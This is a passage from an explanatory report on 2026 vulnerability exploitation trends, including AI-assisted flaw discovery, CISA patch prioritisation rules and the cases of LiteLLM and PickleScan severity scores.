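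A stable percentage is less reassuring when the total is growing. Garrity counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first six months. If the November figure uses the same method, attackers exploited another 868 in the next four and a half months, more than twice as many per month.

The flaws that AI finds don't seem to be unusually dangerous. Of the 1,061 that Garrity could link to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. But safety tools may be riskier than average. Security tools, including Trivy and Microsoft Defender, were among the products that attackers exploited fastest, which Garrity attributes to their wide use and the access they have. Google's researchers also found that attackers are getting better at using AI to exploit flaws after a fix comes out (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

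Abdullahi (2026) argues in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that companies face so many flaws that they need more than a severity score to set priorities. In a June 2026 directive, CISA tells US agencies to consider whether a system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they can fully automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. In the worst cases, agencies must fix the flaw within three days and check for signs of a break-in.

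The LiteLLM flaw and the three PickleScan flaws reported by JFrog all had severity scores of 9.3. Attackers were trying to exploit the LiteLLM flaw within two days, so any gateway open to the internet needed the fix immediately. The public record for CVE-2025-10157, one of the PickleScan flaws, lists only a demonstration. A company that loads strangers' pickle files should still have updated PickleScan promptly, but one that accepts only Safetensors files could have waited for the next routine update.
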